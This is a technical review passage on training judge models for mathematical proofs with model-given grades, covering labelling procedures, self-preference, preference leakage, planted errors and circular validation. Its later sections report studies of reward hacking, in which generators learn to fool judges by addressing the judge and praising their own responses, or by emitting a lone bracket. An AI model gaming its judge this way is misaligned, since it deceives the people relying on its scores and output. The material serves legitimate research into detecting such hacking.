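Before paying for more runs, a team can have the judge grade about 100 solutions that have reference grades, five times each. If the average of the five grades is much closer to the reference grade than a single grade is, more runs may be worth the cost. If the five runs mostly agree and are wrong on the same solutions, the money is better spent on a reference solution, a different judge or more training data.

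## Grades given by models instead of people

More training data requires more grades, and people grade slowly. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four undergraduates grade 864 competition proofs. Two graded each proof and a third settled disagreements. The grading took about 90 hours in total. The team wanted more than 20,000 graded proofs for training. Even at twice the undergraduates' speed, grading them all by hand would have taken over 1,000 hours, so models graded most of them and people spent less than 100 hours checking samples.

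Model grades are also attractive for hard tasks, where human graders miss errors. Huang and colleagues found this when they reviewed proofs that GPT-5 had rejected.

In the simplest method, a large, stronger teacher model grades the solutions, and a smaller judge learns to predict its grades. Combining many checks of each solution can make the grades more accurate than a single verdict. A model can also plant an error in a correct solution, so that we know about the error without asking for a verdict.

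Training a judge on another model's grades may be safer than training it on that model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned their judge on analyses written by the models that had graded their proofs. The judge then reasoned worse than before, probably because it picked up quirks of the other models' style. The team then used only the grades, as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The labelling procedure in DeepSeekMath-V2

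Shao and colleagues started with expert grades and automated the work in stages. At first, they ran the judge several times on each new proof and gave the experts a list of the faults it reported. The experts then mainly had to decide whether those faults were real, which is also what the meta-verifier does. The fully automatic procedure is:

1. The judge writes *n* independent analyses of the proof, each ending in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
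2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault *m* times. An analysis survives if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

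The second step matters because a judge that searches hard for errors also reports some that don't exist. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors led judges to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Suppose a judge reports a nonexistent fault in 20% of its analyses of a correct proof, and we use *n* = 16 and *k* = 2. Without the checks, at least two analyses would report a fault in 86% of correct proofs. If the checks catch 95% of these false reports, only 1% of correct proofs get a low score. Another 14% have one false report left and are either sent to experts or dropped from the set, and 85% get full marks.

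The procedure is weaker against errors that the judge rarely notices. The next table uses the same *n* and *k* for flawed proofs. It assumes that the analyses are independent, that those which find the error give the same low score, and that the checks confirm every real error:

| Chance that one analysis finds the error | Low score | Discarded or sent to experts | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 2% | Under 1% |
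| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 85% |

With 64 analyses, the share of flawed proofs that get full marks falls to 4% in the second row and 53% in the third. But more analyses don't help if the judge never detects the error. Suppose a proof divides an equation by *x* − *y* without ruling out *x* = *y*, and the judge always misses this. Every analysis gives the proof a 1, the meta-verifier has no faults to check, and the proof enters the training set as correct. If the judge detects the error in a later round, it loses the reward because its grade disagrees with the wrong one in the training set, so training discourages it from finding the error.

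Discarding unclear proofs doesn't solve this. In the second row of the table, 70% of the proofs kept without expert review have the wrong grade. Discarding also removes the cases on which the judge is inconsistent, which are often the most useful for training. Cooper and colleagues looked for critiques on which judges disagreed when they built LMCA.

Sending unclear cases to experts keeps them in the set, but training a judge only on such cases can make it reject too many proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* found this with about 2,000 expert-graded proofs, many of them chosen because judges were uncertain. It therefore had models repair flawed proofs, following the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted. This restores the balance, but a flawed proof that the checking models accept will again enter the set as correct.

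### Unanimous verdicts can be wrong

Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 judge each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. They kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. The audit figures suggest that this removed about a quarter of the proofs.

People then audited samples from 30 batches of proofs, where each batch had the same problem source, model and method of writing proofs. Models either solved the problems themselves, reworded official solutions or filled in steps that the team had removed. The team threw out a batch if people agreed with too few of the unanimous verdicts in its sample, and the final threshold was 90%.

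Twelve of the 30 batches failed. People agreed with the models on an average of 94.3% of the proofs in the batches that passed and about 72% in those that failed. In the worst batch, where DeepSeek-V3.1 had filled in missing steps, the unanimous verdicts were right on only half of the 18 proofs.

Another rejected batch consisted of official solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, reworded by GPT-5-mini. All 14 proofs that the models unanimously passed were correct, but nine of the 13 that they unanimously failed were also correct. The strict prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it required the models to reject proofs with non-standard notation or answers that could be simplified further. Because the five verdicts on each proof used the same prompt, they could all repeat its mistakes.

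The 94.3% is probably a little too high, because each batch passed on the basis of only 15 to 28 unanimous verdicts. A batch whose verdicts are right 85% of the time still has about a 40% chance of reaching 90% in a sample of 20. Even so, auditing each batch separately was worthwhile, because the average agreement across all 30 batches, about 85%, would have hidden that some were nearly useless.

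### Errors that more data doesn't remove

Random errors in a teacher's marks largely cancel out over many proofs, so a judge trained on enough marks can learn the right standard even if many of the marks are wrong. But if the teacher adds a point whenever a proof sounds confident, the average mark for confident proofs stays a point too high however many proofs it grades, and the judge learns the extra point as part of the standard.

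A judge can therefore agree very closely with its teacher and much less closely with experts. Suppose the teacher's pass/fail verdicts match the experts' on 850 of 1,000 proofs, and the trained judge's verdicts match the teacher's on 950. If the judge's 50 disagreements with the teacher are spread at random, about 42 are on proofs where the teacher was right and about 8 on proofs where it was wrong. The judge then agrees with the experts on about 815 proofs, or 81.5%. Depending on where the disagreements fall, the figure could be from 80% to 90%.

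Giving credit for impressive writing is a systematic error of this kind. Ma and colleagues found that their final judge sometimes gave high marks to proofs that used sophisticated machinery, such as custom transformations, even though their central claims were false. The judge also treated fatal errors, such as a reduction that doesn't work, as missing justification. Qwen 3.6-27B made a similar mistake on LMCA by overrating worthless model-written critiques. Expert grades corrected this, but training the model on its own ratings would have reinforced it.

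### Favouring related models

A judge may also be too generous to solutions by its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on ProofBench, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. These are the average errors, in points out of 7:

| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
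| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and R1 overrated their own proofs the most, while o3 underrated its own. But o3 was the strictest judge overall, and the other two judges were also least generous to o3's proofs. R1 overrated Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own, so Gemini's proofs may be easy to overrate.

Comparing averages allows for both effects, because each judge and each generator appears in one of the three self-grading results and two of the other six. On average, the judges marked their own proofs 0.68 points too high and other models' proofs 0.30 points too high. Self-preference therefore added roughly 0.4 points, although three models are too few for a precise estimate.

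Some self-preference arises because a model that gets a question wrong by misunderstanding a rule will probably accept the same mistake when it grades the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that the judges they tested passed a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. Expert-written references narrowed the gap.

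A judge can also favour another model that was trained on the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the trained copies, called students, on two chatbot benchmarks.

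The *preference leakage score* measures how much a judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is the judge. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score is 20%.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case neither would be a good check on the other. The score measures only differences between judges, so two judges that favour the same style can have a score of zero even if people wouldn't share that preference.

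Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

| Relation to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The two figures in the second row are for familiar and new prompts. The low score in the last row may have another cause. The judges in that test were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have weaker preferences of any kind.

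The effect shrank when a small model rewrote the students' responses to remove some cues of style but keep the content. The score between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, though a simple trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a familiar style without being able to tell where it comes from. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions.

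Leakage was also much weaker, with a score of 5.2%, when the large models supplied only preferences between pairs of responses and none of the training text. This is encouraging for judges trained only on a teacher's grades. However, Li and colleagues were training chatbots, and a judge might inherit more of its teacher's preferences because it learns to predict them directly.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

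A model can plant errors to help train a judge stronger than itself, because adding an error is easier than finding one. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 planted subtle errors in proofs in a set of 2,000 from ProofWiki, an online library of proofs. o4-mini, which is better at mathematics than GPT-4.1, then trained with reinforcement learning to state its confidence that a proof was correct. The training data contained no problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

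The test used models' solutions to the 2025 USA and International Mathematical Olympiads, which human experts had graded. The trained judge's confidence, rescaled to a mark out of 7, replaced the human mark. On the USA olympiad, the judge's total for a model's six solutions differed from the experts' total by an average of 5.91 points out of 42. This error was 46% smaller than before training and smaller than o3's. On the international olympiad, the trained judge beat the untrained one but not o3.

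Three open-weight models received similar training. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, increased its reward on new planted errors by 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini, but its grading of the olympiad solutions barely improved. Testing only on planted errors would have made the training look more successful for Qwen than for o4-mini. The trained o4-mini also overrated solutions by OpenAI's o-series models, especially its own, so training on planted errors did not prevent self-preference.

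A planted error may also leave the proof correct. The olympiad problem at the start of this reference is about every large enough *n*, so if a model replaces the proof's threshold for *n* with a larger one, the proof still holds. The label is reliable only if someone confirms that the change made the proof wrong.

This is harder when the planted errors have to produce a particular mark. Ospanov and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.6 a correct proof, its marking scheme and a target for the points each part should earn. The model damages some parts, reviews the result, and revises it until the errors match the target in two reviews in a row. Pairs of experts graded a sample of 50 proofs. The intended mark equalled theirs for 67% of the proofs and was within one point for about 83%. Models graded these proofs more accurately than proofs in which people had planted the errors, so a judge tested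 only on model-planted errors would look somewhat more accurate than it is.

Training on these proofs reduced Qwen3.5-9B's root mean squared error from 4.00 to 2.08 points when it had reference material, mainly by removing a bias of 3.23 points. Without reference material, the error fell only from 2.52 to 2.40. Even the larger gain may not carry over to new problems, because the training and test proofs came from the same few contests.

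Planted errors may be less useful for teaching a generator to fix its own work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on worked solutions, 20% of which contained planted errors followed by corrections, but the models didn't learn to correct themselves.

*LeanPRM* uses errors that models make while trying to prove a theorem. The model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean, without feedback from Lean. The first step that fails in Lean and every step after it count as incorrect, unless the failure is only a syntax error.

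A correct mathematical step can also fail because of a poor translation into Lean. In an audit of 99 proofs, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the proofs whose first failure belonged to a class of mainly formal errors. But Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps sound in each of the two most common remaining classes. Other Claude models had written the proofs, so Opus 5 may have been too lenient, but many of the remaining "incorrect" labels are probably wrong.

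### Testing a judge trained on model grades

*Circular validation* means using the same model to grade both the training set and the test set. In the example with 1,000 proofs, the trained judge would score 95% on a test graded by its teacher. A perfect judge would score only 85%, because it would lose a point for each of the teacher's 150 mistakes, so the test would lead us to choose the trained judge over the perfect one.

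The same problem arises when a judge scores a generator it helped to train. Shao and colleagues used their final judge to compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. DeepSeekMath-V2 came first in all five subject areas, but it was the only one of the three trained to score well with this judge. Its contest results are better evidence because experts graded them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

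Circularity can be partial, as with the benchmark that the *LeanPRM* team made with the same procedure as its training data. This table compares the results with those on IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades. The first column gives the share of proofs with every step labelled correctly, and the second averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs:

| Judge | LeanPRM's benchmark | IMO-GradingBench |
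|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Trained on human labels from PRM800K | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no extra training | 71.7% | 80.7% |

The small trained judge beats Claude Sonnet 5 on the team's own benchmark but is 14 points behind it on the human-graded one. The judge may have learned which steps tend to fail in Lean, and Sonnet 5 may overlook errors in proofs it wrote. The training clearly helped on human-graded proofs too, though much less than the first column suggests.

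A human-graded test set is the most important safeguard, and it should include solutions the model graders disagreed on. Yang and colleagues kept such solutions in their test set of 238 proofs, each graded by two people. At that size, an accuracy of about 80% has a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The test set can be far smaller than the training set, so having people grade only the test set saves most of the human work and still shows whether the trained judge agrees with people.

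Choosing a teacher from a different family than the generators reduces self-preference, and using several families of generators stops one style from dominating the set. Xu and colleagues used 12 generators from six families. Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their comparison of judges because it had made the data. But models from different companies aren't guaranteed to judge independently, since one company's model may have learned from another's text.

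Audits work best with separate samples of solutions labelled correct and incorrect, drawn from every generator and method. The *LeanPRM* audit found very few false "correct" labels and many false "incorrect" ones, which a single error rate would not have shown. If an audit finds a systematic error, the same human grades can help to correct it. Li and colleagues used human preferences to test whether GPT-4 favoured models trained on its text. They measured the gap between its rate of errors in favour of these models and its rate of errors against them. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, but a prompt meant to reduce the bias didn't help.

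With these safeguards, a judge trained on model grades can be more accurate than some of the models that gave them. On the human-graded test set, Yang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge was right 82.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the three models that had graded its training data, were right 74.6% and 74.5% of the time. The agreement rule and the audits had removed many of those models' mistakes from the data.

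The team also compared its 8-billion-parameter judge with the one that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained from the same starting model on human grades:

| Judge | Yang and colleagues' test set | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| Trained on human grades from the Open Proof Corpus | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Trained mostly on model grades | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Each judge did best on the test that resembled its training data, but only the one trained mostly on model grades improved on both tests. Variety in the proofs seems to have mattered a lot. When Yang and colleagues trained a judge on a third of the data, without the variety of proof-writing methods, its accuracy on their test set fell to 69.9%, below the starting model's. So audited model grades for a varied set of proofs can be more useful than human grades for a narrow set.

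Model grades have worked best where the grader had an advantage over the judge being trained, such as a known answer, a formal checker, a record of the planted error or many more attempts. Graders of philosophical critiques have fewer such advantages. A model could take a strong critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument and redirect it at the wrong premise. We would know that the new version should rank lower, but not whether it deserved 0.1 or 0.4, so an expert would have to set the scale.

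## Using a judge to select solutions and train generators

In most of the tests described so far, the judge graded solutions that people had already collected. When a judge is used to select solutions or train a generator, its scores also affect which solutions are chosen or written. If it picks the best of 16 proofs, one that it badly overrates is likely to be chosen. If its scores are the reward in training, the generator learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates. Good agreement with experts on a fixed set of solutions therefore doesn't show that a judge is fit for either job.

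Suppose 10% of a generator's proofs deserve 6 points out of 7, 88% deserve 2, and 2% are worthless. The judge marks the first two groups perfectly but gives every worthless proof a 7. Its mean absolute error is only 0.14 points, far below the 0.926 of the best judge on ProofBench. This is what happens when we keep the proof with the highest score:

| Proofs to choose from | Judge's average mark for the chosen proof | True average | True average with perfect choice |
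|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 3.68 | 3.14 | 3.38 |
| 16 | 5.76 | 3.83 | 5.26 |
| 64 | 6.72 | 1.65 | 6.00 |
| 256 | 6.99 | 0.03 | 6.00 |

Picking the proof the judge rates highest helps when there are only a few to choose from. With 64 proofs, the judge's choice is worse than a random one, and with 256 it is almost always worthless, even though the mark the judge gives its choice keeps rising. A graded set of 100 random proofs would contain about two that the judge overrates in this way, which are easy to dismiss as noise.

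### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues tested selection with the 464 new proofs mentioned earlier. OpenAI's o3 had written 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded them all, so we know what every possible choice was worth. The judge was ProofGrader, which takes the median of five o3 marks and has a reference solution and a marking scheme. These are the average expert marks of the chosen proofs:

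| Method of choosing | Average mark out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Perfect choice | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the other two. The figure for perfect choice is probably a little too high, because it uses the highest of 16 expert marks, which is more likely than the others to include a grader's mistake in the proof's favour.

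Finer grades help because a pass/fail judge can't rank the proofs it passes or the proofs it fails. Suppose one of the 16 proofs deserves 7 and three deserve 5, and the judge passes all four. A random choice among them is worth 5.5 on average. On a harder problem, the best proof may deserve only 3. The judge then fails all 16, and the choice among them is random. This second case is common, since even the strongest generators in ProofBench scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

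The pass/fail judge, which the paper describes as naive, may also have lacked ProofGrader's reference material or repeated runs, and this could explain part of the gap. Converting ProofGrader's marks to pass or fail and selecting solutions again would show how much the finer scale contributes by itself.

Ma and colleagues also had o3 compare the proofs in pairs, using either every possible pair or a knockout tournament. Both methods beat a random choice, but ProofGrader beat both. Some of the comparison methods also began to choose worse proofs as the number of candidates grew. Pairwise comparison may still be better where nobody can write a marking scheme, because much of ProofGrader's accuracy comes from the scheme.

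Choosing among 16 proofs is a fairly easy test for the judge. The generator, o3, had never trained against the judge, so its proofs contained only the mistakes it makes without such training.

### QED-Nano and DeepSeekMath-V2

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs, using a judge's marks as the reward. Each training step produced 16 proofs for each of 64 problems, so the judge had to grade 1,024 proofs per step and be fast as well as accurate.

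The team compared candidate judges on two sets of graded solutions. The first had 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. The second had solutions by two Qwen models to 60 of the team's own training problems. This set resembled what the judge would grade in training, but its reference grades came from a model, Gemini 3 Pro.

For each solution *j* to problem *i*, the team subtracted the average mark for that problem:

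$$A_{ij}=r_{ij}-\bar r_i.$$

It then measured the average absolute difference between the values of *A* calculated from the judge's grades and those calculated from the reference grades. If experts give four proofs 0, 1, 2 and 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 7, both sets of grades produce *A* values of −2, −1, 0 and 3. The judge's error on this measure is zero, even though it grades every proof two points too high.

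The measure suits the training method, GRPO, which compares proofs of the same problem. Raising or lowering all the marks for a problem by the same amount leaves these comparisons unchanged, even if the amount differs between problems. But giving an extra point only to confident proofs changes which proofs GRPO makes more likely.

On the human-graded set, the small judge GPT-OSS-20B had an error between 1.21 and 1.57 points, depending on which of five prompts it used. On the second set, its error was 1.19 with medium reasoning and 1.17 with high, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B had an error of 1.16 with medium reasoning. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme slightly increased all three errors. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning and the strictest prompt, because the alternatives were slower and hardly better.

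Before the reinforcement learning, the generator learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. These are the scores after each stage:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With about 2 million tokens per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
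| Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the first two benchmarks. It had also written the marking schemes for training and supplied the reference grades used to choose the judge, so a generator that had learned to suit Gemini's grading would score well on them. IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence because its problems have known final answers. Reinforcement learning added 10 points there, although the training included no problems of that kind. On IMO-ProofBench, reinforcement learning added almost nothing, and the gain made before the extra computation was applied came from imitation.

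An experienced grader on the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The grader agreed with Gemini on most problems, though Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher grades. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation, which the human grader rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues also rewarded the generator for judging its own work. After each proof, the generator writes an assessment with a score *s′*. If the judge gives the proof *s* and rates the quality of the assessment *m*, an output in the right format earns

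$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if it comes with a sound assessment that admits the fault, and nothing if the assessment claims full marks. This discourages false claims only when the judge detects the flaw, because a flawed proof that the judge accepts as correct also earns the full reward if its assessment says it is correct.

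Shao and colleagues therefore trained the judge and then the generator in each round, and used the generator's new proofs as harder training items for the next judge. Experts confirmed the final system's contest results, so the judge's rewards and the repeated checking at test time led to correct proofs.

### When high scores stop meaning better work

QED-Nano's judge had a marking scheme for every problem, and DeepSeekMath-V2's judge continued to be trained on new proofs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead studied fixed judges on general requests, such as writing an essay. This team, from Meta and Yale, is not the one that built DeepSeek-GRM-27B.

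The experiment treated the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality:

1. gpt-oss-120b scored responses from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 graded examples.
2. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these grades. Non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then had reinforcement learning.
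3. Three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against each judge, on other requests, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored the generators' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Most generators trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it.

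With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the training judge's. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples would not have predicted this difference. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

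| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Generators' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics for each request | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Generators trained against the 43-token judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained against the 200-token judge. On average, neither judge did as well as the one with full reasoning.

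Liu and colleagues then read the high-scoring responses. The Llama 3.1 8B generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge no longer did what users asked. Instead, it addressed the judge, misdescribing the task and praising its own response. More than 100 responses followed this pattern. The researchers revised gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the pattern, but the model still gave such responses high scores.

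These responses also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used as a judge in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's, the generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A generator trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training. The other two generators trained against the pointwise reasoning judge scored lower on the benchmark, so how well a generator misleads GPT-4.1 may depend on its starting model.

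The scores from gpt-oss-120b were therefore not evidence of good responses. A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so responses that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. The results for judges trained without imitation fit this explanation, since their generators found ways to fool them that didn't work on gpt-oss-120b. An evaluation that relied only on models would have counted the reasoning judges as a success. The study doesn't show how people would have rated the responses before the misleading pattern became dominant.

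### Which weaknesses generators exploit

Reward hacking can also produce ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators on school mathematics problems against judges that had no reference answer. After training against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted 91% of a generator's answers, up from 57%, but only 25% were correct, down from 33%. One accepted solution followed the right steps but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

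As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, a bigger gain than any judge produced. The smaller generator didn't clearly improve even with correct rewards, so the judges' errors can't fully explain its lack of progress. Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training generally mistook a smaller share of wrong answers for right ones afterwards (a correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and generator).

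In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, accuracy was a much poorer guide. Their judges compared answers with a reference, but some accepted empty responses such as a single curly bracket. A generator can exploit such a flaw only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge rewards it, so the team multiplied the two rates:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f,$$

where *N* is the number of responses per training step, *p* is the share that show the pattern, and *f* is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.2% of responses earns one reward every two steps.

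In 12 of the 36 main runs, generators exploited a flaw in the judge. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. One comparison used two related judges, which were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, generators exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other did on 13%.

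This is compatible with Wang's result. Wang measured judges on the generators' own wrong answers, and the hacked answers were more of the same kind. Testing a judge on ordinary answers can't show how it treats a lone bracket if none of those answers looks like that.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a rare success counts for more. If only one of eight responses gets a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six do. On a hard problem, a response that fools the judge may be the only one that gets a reward. Lyu and colleagues had to teach their generator the patterns beforehand, because they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 natural responses. The exposure formula may predict less well when a generator develops a new pattern late in training,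 as in the gpt-oss-120b study.

Planting a flaw in the judge makes the damage easier to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score when a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell, and hacking began between steps 68 and 478. On a health benchmark, training without the bonus raised the generator's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

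A common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This penalty didn't prevent the collapse with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the same kind of penalty did limit hacking on school mathematics, but a different restraint on the training updates gave better final results. How much the penalty helps may depend on the task and on how long training continues.

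Better instructions can also help a judge catch a known trick. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that increasingly claimed to satisfy a rubric while omitting the derivation it required. Their scores fell when a judge had to quote supporting text for each requirement. But Liu and colleagues' failed attempts with gpt-oss-120b show that warning a judge about a trick isn't always enough.

### Grading the solutions that training produces

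The more general remedy is to keep collecting expert grades as the generator changes. Experts grade a sample of its latest solutions, the team adds these to the graded set and retrains the judge, and the generator then trains against the new judge. In the example at the start of this section, worthless proofs make up 2% of a random sample but 28% of the proofs chosen from groups of 16, so grading the chosen proofs would expose the problem much sooner.

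In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the best evidence for repeated retraining. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter generator and small judges that output only a score. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 requests, and a new judge learned from the preferences between them.

After one round, a generator that moved far enough from its starting point had a true score below zero. After four rounds, this no longer happened. Training the judge on responses from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some hacking remained after the fourth.

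Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the generator from its original state in each round worked best. A generator that continued from its hacked version couldn't recover, even with a better judge. A team with a hacked generator therefore needs an earlier copy of it as well as new grades.

However, a 7-billion-parameter model both supplied the preferences in this experiment and measured the true score. The results show that retraining brings a judge closer to the grades it learns from, but not that human grades would work as well, since people make mistakes too and can provide far fewer grades. Shao and colleagues used expert grades on new proofs in their early rounds, but didn't run a comparison without those grades.

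Fixing one weakness may expose another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and the generator exploited a different pattern each time. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) had more lasting success with proofs in Lean. After inspecting fake proofs that had passed, the team repaired the checking program and resumed training from an earlier step, which largely stopped the cheating. Unlike a retrained judge, which only becomes less likely to accept a forbidden construction, a program can rule it out completely.

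A small number of new grades can show when to stop training. For a judge about as noisy as o3, 50 expert grades measure its bias on the latest proofs to within about 0.33 points. If the judge was accurate on average before training and now overrates proofs by one point, this sample will almost certainly reveal the change. The sample should include random solutions as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a judge retrained only on overrated failures may learn to mark down anything the new generator writes.
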